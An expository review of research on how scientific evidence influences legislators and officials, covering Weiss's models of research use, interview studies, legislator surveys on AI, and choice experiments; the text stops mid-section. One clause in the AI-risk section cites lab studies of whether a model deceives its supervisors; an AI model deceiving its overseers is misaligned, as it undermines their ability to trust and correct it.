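# How research evidence reaches government decision-makers and legislators

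## What it means for research to influence policy

Research influences policy when a finding, or a way of thinking that came out of research, changes what people in government believe, argue for or decide. The field that studies how this happens is called knowledge utilization, or research use. It took shape in the United States in the 1970s, when scholars began to ask what the government was doing with the social science it paid for. Evert Lindquist, a political scientist interviewed in Dale (2003), *In Conversation*, recalled that these scholars found officials often had not used the research at all, and that some policies supposedly based on it had not worked.

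Much of this work concerns schools, health care, welfare and criminal justice. Governments now also face newer research on whether AI systems can cause serious harm, and it is unclear how far the older findings apply to it.

### Who decides, and when research can reach them

Decision-makers are the legislators, legislative staff, ministers, civil servants and regulators who decide on policy or advise those who do. Research can reach them at several points. Before a policy is drafted, the condition it addresses has to get onto the agenda, the short list of matters that a government treats as problems. Descriptive research helps put it there. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) gives the example of figures on a slowdown in small-business start-ups. At the drafting stage, staff and civil servants compare options, and a trial of competing designs (of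 school vouchers, for example) can show them what each would do.

By the time of a vote, many legislators have taken a side, and a study is more likely to help them argue than to change their minds. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* describes interviews in which state legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin said that understanding research also helped them ask better questions and earn their colleagues' trust. A statute usually leaves details to regulators, who write rules specifying which firms must report, which tests they must run, and what threshold triggers a duty. Officials then carry out the policy and may change it in response to an evaluation of the results.

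Policies seldom go through these steps in order. The National Research Council found many competing models of policy making but none that was generally accepted. Timing also matters a good deal. Lindquist thought that a system with no reason to change will not take in ideas that challenge it, so new research has to wait for a "policy window", such as a change of government or a shock from another field.

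### Seven meanings of use, and the usual three

Carol Weiss, the American sociologist whose ideas still organise the field, had met non-use at first hand. In the 1960s the US government asked her to evaluate one of its anti-poverty programmes. She delivered three volumes and, as Dale tells it, heard nothing back. In 1979 she published a paper that separated seven things people may mean when they say that a government uses research. A wiki of paper summaries sets them out in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*:

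1. On the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to application. Weiss thought this rare in social science, whose findings seldom compel anyone to act and seldom turn into a technology.
2. On the problem-solving model, people agree on a goal but lack information, and research supplies it. Either the study already exists or officials commission one.
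3. On the interactive model, researchers are one group among many (journalists, planners, interest groups, politicians' aides) who pool what they know to make sense of a problem.
4. On the political model, decision-makers have already taken a stand for reasons of interest or ideology, and research becomes ammunition for it.
5. On the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency may point to a study to deflect criticism, or fund well-known academics because it wants their prestige and support.
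6. On the enlightenment model, concepts and general ideas from many studies spread through the informed public and shape how officials see an issue.
7. Lastly, research may be one intellectual pursuit among others in a society. Researchers and policy makers then follow the same fashions of thought, and policy shapes research as much as research shapes policy.

Weiss criticized the problem-solving model most, which is how most people picture research influencing policy. It requires a well-defined decision, people with authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and someone who knows what information is missing. The findings have to be clear, arrive while the decision is still open, make sense to the people deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss acknowledged that a study occasionally changes a decision, but usually a narrow, low-level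 one.

Most later writers use fewer categories. In instrumental use, a research finding directly changes a particular decision. In conceptual use, research changes how people understand a problem without settling any one decision. In symbolic use, someone cites research to defend a position they already hold or to justify delay. Weiss's problem-solving model is instrumental, her enlightenment model is conceptual, and her political and tactical models are symbolic. Her interactive model does not fit clearly into any of these categories because it describes how research reaches policymakers without specifying how they use it.

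The National Research Council's longer list separates tactical from symbolic use and adds "imposed" use, where a mandate requires agencies to apply research. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, point out that taking part in a study may change how officials think, regardless of the findings.

Some use of research is purely instrumental. For example, a formula based on census counts determines how many seats each American state gets in the House of Representatives. But the National Research Council regarded such cases as exceptions, and cited an estimate that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

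Scientists often complain about symbolic use, which sounds like misuse. The National Research Council defended it in part, arguing that once one side uses evidence, the other side finds that evidence harder to ignore, and over time more of the argument relies on research. This defence seems right for a legislator who cites a study to support a bill, but it is weaker for someone who calls for more research mainly to prevent action.

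### Enlightenment and knowledge creep

Weiss thought that social research most often influences policy through enlightenment. Her central claim, in a 1977 article quoted by Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, was that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems." Ideas from many studies reach officials gradually over years, and affect what they see as a problem and which remedies they think of.

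Weiss did not assume that the ideas would be good, and she wrote in 1979 that the process might come to resemble "endarkenment". A striking but mistaken result can spread by the same path as a sound one, and can do so faster.

The fullest evidence came from Weiss, in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980). She and two colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental-health agencies and asked whether they consciously used social science research when making decisions. Eleven per cent said they never did. Another 22 per cent objected to the word "consciously" but thought that research entered their work somehow. Ten per cent said yes but could not say how, and half described general uses such as keeping up with the field. Only 7 per cent described a fairly concrete use of research. When pressed, most could name a study they had found useful, though some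 just took a title off the bookshelf.

Weiss had two explanations. The first was that officials do not store research separately. They read a paper in light of what they already know, and it merges with conversations, television, programme records and their own experience until they cannot say which part came from where. This is the "creep" in her title. The second was that officials often denied making decisions, which surprised her. An early version of the interview asked what kinds of decisions they made, but the question made them so uncomfortable that the team dropped it. Federal officials said that Congress and the local agencies made the decisions. State officials described themselves as a conduit for money. Local directors said they did what the rules allowed.

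She took these denials seriously, because policy often forms without anyone deciding on it. A local programme telephones a federal agency to ask what to do when more people apply than it has places for. A member of staff gives off-the-cuff advice based only on what they already believe. Three more cities ring with similar questions, staff repeat the advice, and before long it is policy. Nobody in that sequence sat down with a list of options, so nobody had an occasion to introduce a study.

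The weakness of the creep argument is that creep is hard to tell apart from no influence at all. An official who absorbed research and forgot the source gives much the same answer as one who is being polite to an interviewer. Weiss anticipated this objection and replied that the rest of the interviews had convinced her team that the answers were honest. They may well have been, but an honest official can still be wrong about where an idea came from, and Weiss herself called the effects "ultimately unmeasurable".

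### Two communities, or one with a blurred edge

Nathan Caplan, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, gave the best-known account of why research and government fail to connect. His 1979 two-communities theory holds that researchers and policy makers belong to separate communities with different languages, values, rewards and professional circles. Researchers gain by adding complications and resisting a final answer, while officials need something simple enough to act on quickly. Officials also want to know what will happen, but researchers speak in probabilities. If Caplan is right, the remedy is to translate research for officials through plainer summaries and go-betweens who know both communities.

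The theory names many obstacles but, as the National Research Council complained, does not say which matter most. A more basic objection is that many people belong to both communities. Newman, Cherney and Head (2015), in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, drew on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian officials and concluded that the picture of two separate communities may mislead, since some officials value and use academic work far more than others. Newman (2014), in *Revisiting The 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation*, reported that officials who say they use it are more likely to hold postgraduate degrees and to have worked in a university. Newman and colleagues also stressed the division within government between politicians and administrators, which the two-community picture hides.

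### Technical evidence on AI risk

For AI, companies are a third group to consider, because they produce much of the evidence. Technical evidence on AI risk comes in four main forms. Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks. Laboratory studies are controlled experiments on how models behave (for instance, whether a model will deceive the people supervising it) or on what people can do with a model's help. Incident investigations reconstruct how an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In expert syntheses, a panel reviews the other evidence and judges what follows from it.

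AI companies test their own models and publish some of the results when they release the models. Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models. Universities and non-profit groups do much of the remaining work, and often publish it as preprints, which are papers made public before peer review.

Weiss was writing about social science, so her conclusions may need adjusting for AI research. A capability evaluation is easier to turn into a rule than a theory of poverty is, because a regulator can require companies to run the test. This favours instrumental use, but the company that knows most about a model has a commercial interest in what the tests show, and outsiders may lack the access to check. Models also change quickly, so a sound finding may describe a system that its maker has replaced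 by the time a bill comes to a vote.

### One study, three uses

To illustrate the differences, suppose a university group recruits 200 people with no scientific training and gives them a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous laboratory one. Half can use an AI model, and the other half have only a search engine. Forty of the 100 people with the model complete the task, compared with ten of the 100 without it.

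A regulator happens to be drafting a rule on the tests that companies must run before they release a model, and the draft requires only written questions and answers. An official reads the study, and the next draft also requires a trial with novices. This is an example of instrumental use. An investigator with access to both drafts, and to the emails sent in between, could date the change and connect it to the study. The final rule might not cite the study, and even a citation would not show that an earlier draft had required less testing.

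As an example of conceptual use, suppose a legislator's aide has always thought AI misuse meant experts working faster. She hears about the study second-hand, from a newspaper and then a talk, and begins to think about people who would do harm if they had the skill. Two years later, while working on a bill about the sale of laboratory equipment, she asks what an untrained buyer could do with an AI model, and the bill changes as a result. By then she could not name the study. An investigator might notice new language in memos and hearings from around that time, but the language would look the same if she had picked up the idea from a film.

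Meanwhile a senator who introduced a licensing bill a year before the study quotes its figures of forty and ten in a speech, a press release and a television interview. An opponent of the bill cites the same study, says that 200 people is too few, and proposes a commission to investigate before anyone votes. Both uses are symbolic, and they leave by far the best records. The dates indicate this, since each politician held the position before the study appeared, but they are not quite proof. Some of the officials Weiss interviewed said that research had reassured them in views they already held, and the senator may have been about to drop the bill when the study appeared.

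### Why no single method can observe all three

An investigator can trace research influence forward from a study or back from a decision. Davies and Nutley note that tracing a study forward raises the question of where to look and for how long. In the example, this approach would lead directly to the senator but probably not to the aide. Tracing the rule back would lead to the regulator's official if the files were open, but the investigator would also find everything else that influenced the rule and would have to separate the study's effect from the rest.

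Interviews can reveal people's thinking, which documents rarely do. But the aide has forgotten her source, and the senator has good reason to say that the evidence persuaded him. Counting citations in official documents would detect the senator's use of the research but not the aide's. In an experiment, the researcher chooses at random who sees the study, and so can show that seeing it changed people's answers, which none of the other methods can do. But most experiments measure those answers soon afterwards and on the same subject, so they would probably miss the aide's change of mind, which took two years to matter and influenced a different bill.

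The categories are also hard to apply because one person can use research in all three ways. An official in Weiss's interviews described reading research to clarify his or her own thinking before taking a position, and then hunting for every article that would support it. The National Research Council doubted that users could distinguish such motives even in themselves. To show instrumental use, an investigator must also know what the decision would have been without the research, and nobody recorded that for most decisions.

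## Interviews and surveys: what officials and legislators say they use

Since Weiss interviewed mental-health officials about their use of research, other researchers have put similar questions to legislators, ministers and civil servants. Most of the studies are small, and the people who agree to take part tend to like research already. These studies are still the best source on what officials think they are doing, and the answers agree quite well on a few points.

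### The stage at which research helps

For *Developing Good Taste in Evidence*, Jewell and Bero (2008) interviewed 28 American state legislators and administrators about using evidence in health policy. The interviewees complained of limited budgets, interest groups, and research that was scarce, weak or hard to get. They said research was easier to use when someone tied it to concrete effects and costs, or reframed an issue so that existing studies applied to it. In *Why evidence-informed policy is hard*, the blogger afrakt quoted some of the article's bleaker remarks. One official, who had to judge whether a new medical procedure worked, admitted, "I talked to my brother-in-law and I Googled it." Another said that if a legislature's leaders think government has no business providing health care, evidence about health care will not persuade them.

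Apollonio and Bero (2017), in *Interpretation and use of evidence in state policymaking*, asked at which stage of policymaking research matters. They interviewed 12 state legislators, 10 public-health officials and two people who had been both. All 24 had been at least twice to a workshop on how to read medical studies. Each described two or three health policies they had worked on, including cases where research had or had not made a difference. Apollonio and Bero analysed the interviews using political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when, at the same time, people see a problem, someone has a remedy and the politics allow it.

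This evidence suggests that research matters mostly in choosing a solution. Twelve of the 24 people, including nine of the 14 with experience as legislators, said that new proposals came from what constituents, relatives and friends wanted. Most of the legislators thought this was right. Once a proposal existed, research helped them compare it with others and reject bad ones. One administrator described families who brought in a study of a treatment they wanted the state to support. Officials asked how many children had taken part (about five) and whether there was a control group (there wasn't), and the families backed down.

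The 24 officials often lacked research when they needed it. Twenty said a lack of relevant studies was a problem, and 19 had done hurried reviews of their own, sometimes in minutes. One had to decide whether to cover an operation while the patient was on the way into surgery. When asked whether research or politics counted for more in choosing between options, eleven said research and eleven said politics.

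These two studies do not independently confirm each other, because both drew their interviewees from the same workshop. However, *Increasing the use of evidence in health policy* (Campbell, Redman and colleagues, 2009) reports similar findings from interviews with senior health policy makers in New South Wales, Australia, who said they used research for the content of policies but not often to set the agenda.

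### Issues that leave room for research

Karen Bogenschneider, a specialist in family policy, led the interviews in which Indiana and Wisconsin legislators said that understanding research earned them their colleagues' trust. She and Bret Bogenschneider explain in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the team approached 123 legislators, who nominated another 32 as exemplary users of research. The team added 13 other key figures, such as governors, former legislators and heads of lobbying firms. The response rates were 60 per cent for the first group, 84 per cent for the nominees and 100 per cent for the other key figures, which is very good for politicians.

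These legislators said that research carried little weight on polarised moral questions such as reproductive rights, or on ideological questions, where the real disagreement is about whether government is the problem or the solution. They said that tragic personal stories also outweighed research, and one Republican said that "research is screwed" when a bill is named after somebody.

Research had more influence on new issues, such as opioids, concussions and rural internet access, because legislators had not yet taken positions on them. It also had more influence on technical matters and where the parties already agreed that something had to change, as with criminal justice reform. A Republican who worked on property-tax assessment and land annexation estimated that technical matters made up about 80 per cent of the agenda, and said that these matters had no party line and no big donor who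 cared. If this one legislator's guess is roughly right, anyone who studies only the famous controversies will underestimate how often research matters.

Some legislators have more reason to use research than others. Nobody can read hundreds of bills in a session, so legislators specialise and ask each other what position to take on bills outside their own field. Specialists read research in depth to keep their reputation for expertise. Members of the minority party also rely on research, since they have few other ways to win an argument.

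The same legislators said that research matters most early on, when a bill is still in committee. By then, someone has usually decided that there is a problem, so "early" in Bogenschneider's interviews may well be the stage at which Apollonio and Bero's interviewees were comparing remedies. If so, Bogenschneider's finding is consistent with what Apollonio and Bero heard about problems coming from constituents.

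### What they mean by evidence

A legislator who says they have looked at the evidence could mean a randomised trial or a phone call from a constituent. All 24 of Apollonio and Bero's interviewees meant peer-reviewed research, and mentioned features such as large samples and control groups. This is roughly what one would expect from people who had twice chosen to attend a workshop on the subject. But 14 of them also said that research needed a story to go with it. One legislator, who had no personal interest in anecdotes, used to send health officials to find some that supported the officials' side, because "I need one to fight politically." An administrator recalled a legislator with oral herpes who wanted a state register of people with herpes, but dropped the idea on learning that it would have to include people with the oral kind.

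The Indiana and Wisconsin legislators judged research less by its methods than by its source. They wanted a source with a reputation for being reliable and nonpartisan, because they had to negotiate with opponents who would also need to believe it. They thought such research was hard to find. Civil servants appear to have similar preferences. *Evidence-based Practices and US State Government Civil Servants* (Cheng, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 323 civil servants in three states and interviewed 36. Given a hypothetical choice of programmes to fund, the civil servants preferred those that independent research bodies had evaluated, and those from their own state.

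In the same survey, 54 per cent said they found evidence-based practices (programmes and methods with research behind them) useful in decisions about budgets, policy and contracts, and 68 per cent expected to benefit from evidence in future. Respondents named as obstacles a lack of time and money, the number of people who share each decision, and a shortage of evidence about some communities. The 54 per cent figure doesn't show how many people had used such practices or what they had in mind when they called them useful.

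People within a single government can mean quite different things by "evidence". In *What counts as evidence for policy?*, MacKillop and Downe asked 34 people involved in Welsh policy, including ministers, civil servants, members of the Welsh Parliament, scholars and staff of civil society groups, to sort 40 statements about evidence. Participants placed the statements on a pyramid-shaped grid from −4 (most disagree) to +4 (most agree). The grid had room for only two statements at each end, so they had to prioritise. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to group people who had arranged the statements similarly. Twenty-seven of the 34 fell clearly into one of four profiles.

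Twelve were idealists about evidence-based policy. They thought evidence must be rigorous and policy makers have a duty to use it impartially, though even they agreed only mildly that randomised trials are the gold standard. Six took an inclusive view. They counted anything that adds to the understanding of an issue as evidence, and they also wanted it to be systematic and to come from many studies. Five were pragmatists, who thought that what counts as evidence varies between professions and that some of it cannot be measured. They ranked individual stories higher than any other group did. The last four took a political view. They thought that people will always contest evidence, that it reflects who has power, and that its definition depends on what one wants to know and why.

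All the participants said their understanding of evidence had changed over their careers, and many contrasted their academic training with what they had needed in government. The inclusive group had spent an average of almost 15 years in their current jobs, compared with fewer than eight for the idealists. This fits the idea that experience broadens people's views, but the groups are far too small to establish it.

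### Using the researcher instead of the research

Officials who have to decide immediately often ask outsiders they trust. Seventeen of the 24 people in Apollonio and Bero's study had done this, and those they asked included interest groups, relatives and academics at nearby universities. For *Galvanizers, Guides, Champions, and Shields* (2011), Haynes, Gillespie and colleagues interviewed 32 Australians, mostly civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers, about what they used public-health researchers for.

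Haynes and colleagues found that officials used researchers for four purposes: to find ideas that could get a policy moving, to get clarification and advice, to persuade other people, and to defend a policy against its critics. The first resembles conceptual use and the last two are close to symbolic use, but Haynes and colleagues found that their categories overlapped and did not wholly fit the existing models. The officials said they wanted robust argument and creative thinking from experts, not compliance, and they valued expert opinion when there was too little research to base a decision on.

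Advice that researchers give in person seems especially relevant to AI, where officials may have to decide before anyone has done a study that would help. A researcher in the room can answer a question that no paper addresses, partly from tacit knowledge, meaning what a person has learned from experience and cannot easily put in writing. If the official later tells an interviewer that no study influenced the decision, that will be accurate but will leave out the researcher's influence.

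### State legislators on AI

AI was new and technical when American states began to legislate on it, so by Bogenschneider's account research should have had a good chance of being used. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf.

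Respondents rated how much they had heard about AI, from nothing at all to a lot, and reported whether they had followed the issue, met lobbyists or voted on a bill. Nobody tested what they knew, and the analysis concentrates on attitudes and party, so the survey is a poor guide to legislators' knowledge of AI.

Their attitudes were more cautious than one might expect at that date, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Seventy-three per cent agreed that its social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would not be too hard to address. Ninety-six per cent said that AI should be carefully managed, though it is difficult to imagine a politician saying that it should be carelessly managed. The parties were close on general worries and much further apart on formal regulation, the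 police and the military:

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
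| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The large gaps between the parties are probably real, but the small ones are hard to interpret. The sample included about 43 Democrats, a third of the total, and roughly 84 Republicans. With groups of that size, a true difference of ten points would usually fail to reach statistical significance. So when Jacobson and colleagues report no significant difference on a question, the parties may have agreed, or the survey may have been too small to detect their disagreement.

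Respondents also ranked seven groups by how important it was for policymakers to listen to each on questions about AI's ethical and social effects. Both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Companies produce much of the technical evidence on AI risk, and legislators judge research largely by its source, so a company's own capability evaluation might persuade Republicans more than Democrats. This is a guess, because the questions were about policing, weapons, jobs, cars and online recommendations, and did not mention capability evaluations.

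The same paper examines two Colorado debates, which gives a partial check on the claim that legislators listen to academics. No academic testified on a 2021 bill about the use of AI in insurance, and it passed on a party-line vote. Six academics testified in favour of a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans supported it. But the first bill regulated private insurers, who opposed it in large numbers, while the second restricted police and schools, some of whom wanted restrictions, so it might have won some Republican support even if no academics had testified.

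### Flattering answers and willing respondents

People who know that an interviewer values research have a reason to claim they use it. Bero had taught part of the workshop her interviewees attended, so the team hired a separate interviewer, though the invitation letter still came from her. The team also checked accounts against documents, press reports and other interviewees from the same state. These checks can confirm that a policy passed, but they are much less useful for showing what an official was thinking.

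People may also describe how things ought to work. One of the Welsh participants disagreed with the statement that evidence is whatever officials and ministers find acceptable, but explained: "I agree this is what happens but it should not be the case." The grid therefore recorded disagreement, even though the participant thought the statement described what happens. MacKillop and Downe acknowledge that they did not examine whether people in some profiles gave more of these idealised answers than people in others.

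Still, a wish to look good cannot fully explain officials' answers, because they also admit to much that is unflattering. The official with the brother-in-law is one example. Another comes from *Does engagement predict research use?*, which analyses a 2016 survey of readers of The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Readers who worked in politics or government were more likely than others to say they had used an article to support a decision already made, which is called symbolic use. They may have admitted this because many officials have to carry out and justify decisions made by somebody else.

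Selection is a more serious problem. Apollonio and Bero interviewed 24 of the 35 people who qualified, a respectable proportion, but all 35 had volunteered for the workshop more than once. *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, a companion paper by Haynes and colleagues, explains that they asked influential researchers to name laws on which the researchers had personally seen policymakers use research, and then approached the policymakers involved. This meant that a second witness had vouched for each original case, but also that officials who ignore research had almost no chance of being included. The AI survey went to every state legislator with an email address on the list, but 98 per cent did not reply. Jacobson and colleagues show that those who did were fairly typical in sex, chamber and length of service, though Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. But there is no such comparison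 for interest in AI, which is probably what makes a legislator answer a survey about it.

Samples like these can show how research gets used, but not how often. They also make some negative findings more convincing. If enthusiasts trained in reading studies say that research has little to do with which problems they take up, the average legislator is unlikely to rely on it more.

### Why asking misses conceptual use

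Officials also forget which research shaped their views, through the knowledge creep that Weiss described, so they report less influence than there was. Because flattery raises the reported figure and forgetting lowers it, there is no obvious way to correct it.

The design of the interviews adds to the difficulty, because an interviewer who asks for cases of research use will hear about occasions when someone presented a study, but not about gradual changes in what an official regards as a problem. Suppose newspapers report a series of studies on a disease, and a year later constituents begin asking their legislator for a screening programme. The legislator truthfully tells the interviewer that the idea came from constituents, and the interviewer records that research played no part in defining the problem. Apollonio and Bero come close to this point when they suggest that researchers who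 want to draw attention to a problem might do better to address constituents than policymakers.

In New South Wales, the researchers whom Campbell and colleagues interviewed felt that their work had raised awareness and helped to set policy agendas, while the policy makers said they did not often use research for that purpose. The policy makers may have absorbed ideas without knowing that they came from research. It is equally plausible that the researchers overestimated their influence, and more interviews with either group would not settle the question.

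Interviewers can learn somewhat more by asking how an official's understanding of a problem has changed and what prompted the change, without mentioning research, and by interviewing the same person again some years later. But officials whose understanding has changed cannot say how they would see the problem if the research had never appeared. Randomised tests of stated preferences address this by comparing people who receive different information, though the choices are usually hypothetical.

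## Experiments on weighing personal experience against research

Experiments avoid some of the problems of faulty memory and flattering answers, because researchers randomly assign what each official reads. Most measure how much weight officials give a study when something else, often someone's personal experience, conflicts with it.

"Experience" can mean at least three things. The first is what has happened in an official's own life. For example, a minister who once lost a job has views about unemployment offices. Watching a demonstration of an AI system is probably closest to this kind. The second is professional tacit knowledge, such as a school inspector's sense of which reforms teachers will quietly ignore. The third is other people's stories, which reach officials through constituents, lobbyists and witnesses. These kinds of experience deserve different amounts of trust. An inspector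 has seen hundreds of schools, whereas a constituent's story is one case, usually one that somebody had a reason to tell.

### How much weight a study deserves

It is hard to say that officials trust experience too much without some idea of how much trust would be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a benchmark. Suppose an official has run job-training programmes for years and expects a new one to raise employment by 2 percentage points. She is unsure, with a standard deviation of 2, so she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 0 and 4. Then she reads a study which found that the programme raised employment by 8 points, with a standard error of 2. (The standard error is roughly how far chance would throw the estimate off.)

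Her uncertainty and the study's are the same size, so each deserves half the weight, and she should now expect 5 points. In general:

weight on the study = (her standard deviation)² ÷ [(her standard deviation)² + (the study's standard error)²]

Her new estimate is her old one plus that fraction of the gap between her old estimate and the study's. If the study had been larger, with a standard error of 1, the weight would be 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent, and she should expect 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 points.

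This assumes that the study measured the effect in her own city. Suppose it came from another country, and the true effects in the two places could easily differ by 3 points. As a guide to her own city, the study now has a variance of 1² + 3² = 10. The weight on the study falls to 4 ÷ 14, and she should end up at 3.7. A bigger sample would hardly help, because even a study with no sampling error should only bring her to 3.8. So an official who gives little weight to an excellent study from elsewhere may be reasoning well, as may one who discounts a capability evaluation of an AI model that its maker has since replaced.

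| Her own estimate | The study | Weight on the study | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (standard deviation 2) | 8 (standard error 2) | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 (standard deviation 2) | 8 (standard error 1) | 80% | 6.8 |
| 2 (standard deviation 2) | 8 (standard error 1), from a place where the effect may differ by 3 | 29% | 3.7 |
| 2 (standard deviation 0.5) | 8 (standard error 1) | 20% | 3.2 |

In the last row, the official is very sure of herself. The rule takes her confidence as given, whether or not it is justified. An official who has seen three programmes, and remembers the two that failed, may feel as certain as one who has seen fifty.

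The rule forbids giving a study more weight because its conclusion is welcome. But a very surprising result can be a fair reason to suspect that the researchers made a mistake, so it is hard to conclude that people are biased just because they resisted a study.

### What a local expert's word is worth

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) surveyed 172 policy professionals, giving them choices that involved both professional knowledge and research. About half were government officials from low- and middle-income countries, and the rest worked for aid agencies and international organisations. Most were attending week-long workshops on impact evaluation, which is research on what a programme caused. The researchers offered a chocolate to recruit the last 16 outside the cafeteria at the World Bank's headquarters.

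Each person saw pairs of imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment and said which they would recommend. The descriptions varied at random in the effect a study had found (0, 5 or 10 percentage points) and in the study's precision, method and location. They also varied in whether a local expert recommended the programme.

The analysis estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds that someone picks a programme. Among the government officials, every extra point of effect multiplied the odds by 1.050, and an expert's recommendation multiplied them by 1.298. To express the recommendation in points, one asks how many points would raise the odds by the same amount. That is the *x* for which 1.050 to the power *x* equals 1.298:

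*x* = ln(1.298) ÷ ln(1.050) ≈ 5.3

The researchers report 5.4 points, presumably because they used unrounded figures. They compare this with a median effect of 5.1 points across 36 programmes that pay families to keep children in school. An official who followed these averages would give up roughly the whole benefit of a typical programme to get a local expert's approval.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Its standard error is 3.0, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 11 points, and it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence that the recommendation had some effect on the officials' choices is stronger, with that result significant at the 5 per cent level. The recommendation's value in points is less certain because it also depends on how much the officials cared about each point. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2025) put the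 figure at 5.0 in the published article. Among the aid-agency staff in the 2024 draft, it was 2.9.

A study from the official's own country had a 6.4-point advantage over one from a different region of the world, a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A study from a neighbouring country had no detectable advantage. This is a little odd from a Bayesian point of view, since neighbours often resemble each other, but the sample may have been too small to detect a modest preference.

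Giving up 6.4 points for local evidence could be rational if programmes work very differently from country to country. But a careful Bayesian would not give every local study the same bonus, because a local study that found no effect is a stronger reason to reject the programme than a foreign study with the same result. The 6.4 points are an average across studies that found large effects and studies that found none, so they cannot show whether officials made this distinction.

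The local expert's recommendation may draw on tacit knowledge, on the same published studies, or on both, and Vivalt and colleagues told participants nothing about the expert's reasons. The officials were also deferring to someone else's experience rather than weighing their own. This may be easier, and it resembles what the officials in Haynes and colleagues' interviews did when they consulted researchers in person.

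### Large effects and the halo around them

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) tested whether officials notice how good a study is, which they must do to give it the right weight. The three work with the People Lab, a research group at Harvard. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties. Each participant saw four tables, each comparing two imaginary programmes on 15 features, and for each one said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

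The size of the effect mattered far more than anything else:

| Change in the description | Increase in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Can use the city's existing processes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
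| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

A focus group, a guided discussion with some of a programme's participants, can reveal why the programme annoyed them, but it is a very poor way to find out whether the programme reduced evictions. Yet a large effect helped a programme about equally whether the evidence for it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment.

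Spohn and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is a halo effect, in which one attractive feature improves people's opinion of unrelated features. They asked participants to rate each study's internal validity (whether it really shows what caused the result) and external validity (whether the result would hold elsewhere). Effect sizes were assigned to programmes at random, so the studies of programmes with large effects were no better on average. Yet participants rated those studies 0.33 standard deviations higher on internal validity, and 0.17 higher on external validity, than studies of programmes with no effect.

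A little of this is defensible, because in studies of the same size, a large difference is less likely than a small one to be due to chance. But a large effect can still come from other errors. If the tenants who joined an eviction programme were already better off, the programme will look more effective than it is. A spectacular result from a weak study should make officials examine the method more closely, but the participants seem to have examined it less closely.

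The units used to report a result also mattered. In the housing scenario, a large effect could be described as a fall in evictions of half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points, or 25 per cent of the city's 6 per cent rate. Programmes with large effects did over 10 points better when the table gave the percentage change than when it gave standard deviations or percentage points.

The sample limits what one can conclude about politicians. The team emailed 227,721 people, and 0.7 per cent answered. Only 2.5 per cent of respondents, about 43 people, were elected. Most of the rest were junior managers and front-line staff, who may propose programmes more often than they choose between them. A housing officer may well care more than a mayor about whether the city must hire someone.

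### Education officials and the method of a study

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, tested whether officials would still ignore method when they could not see a study's results. The 2,079 participants worked for state and local education agencies in the United States. They chose between pairs of studies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The descriptions gave each study's method, size and setting, but not its findings.

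The officials still showed no clear preference for a study that compared the winners and losers of an admissions lottery over one that simply compared pupils at the two kinds of school. The simple comparison is weaker because families who seek out a charter school may differ from those who do not. Most of the officials had come across the idea of random assignment, since about three-quarters correctly answered a test question on it. Those with higher scores on the whole test were somewhat more likely to choose the lottery study. Perhaps many people recognise the principle in a test question but do not think of it when they see the word "lottery" in a table.

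Education officials did prefer larger studies. They were 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study with 2,000 pupils than one with 500, and 14 points more likely to choose a study of ten sites than a study of one. Brazilian mayors similarly paid more for studies with large samples, according to *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021). The education officials also preferred studies from places like their own. Each percentage point of difference in the share of poor pupils lowered the chance of choosing a study by 0.3 points.

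The officials' preference for several sites makes sense on the Bayesian benchmark. When a programme's effect varies from place to place, researchers can estimate that variation from ten sites but not from a thousand extra pupils at one site. These officials appear to be reasonably good at judging whether a result will apply elsewhere, but worse at judging whether it is true in the first place.

### How much one study moves a belief

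Nakajima next measured how officials responded to research results. The officials first predicted how much charter schools in a particular city would raise maths scores. They were randomly assigned to receive nothing, a forecast by other education officials, the researchers' estimate, or that estimate with a short, plain explanation of how a lottery study works. They then made a second prediction.

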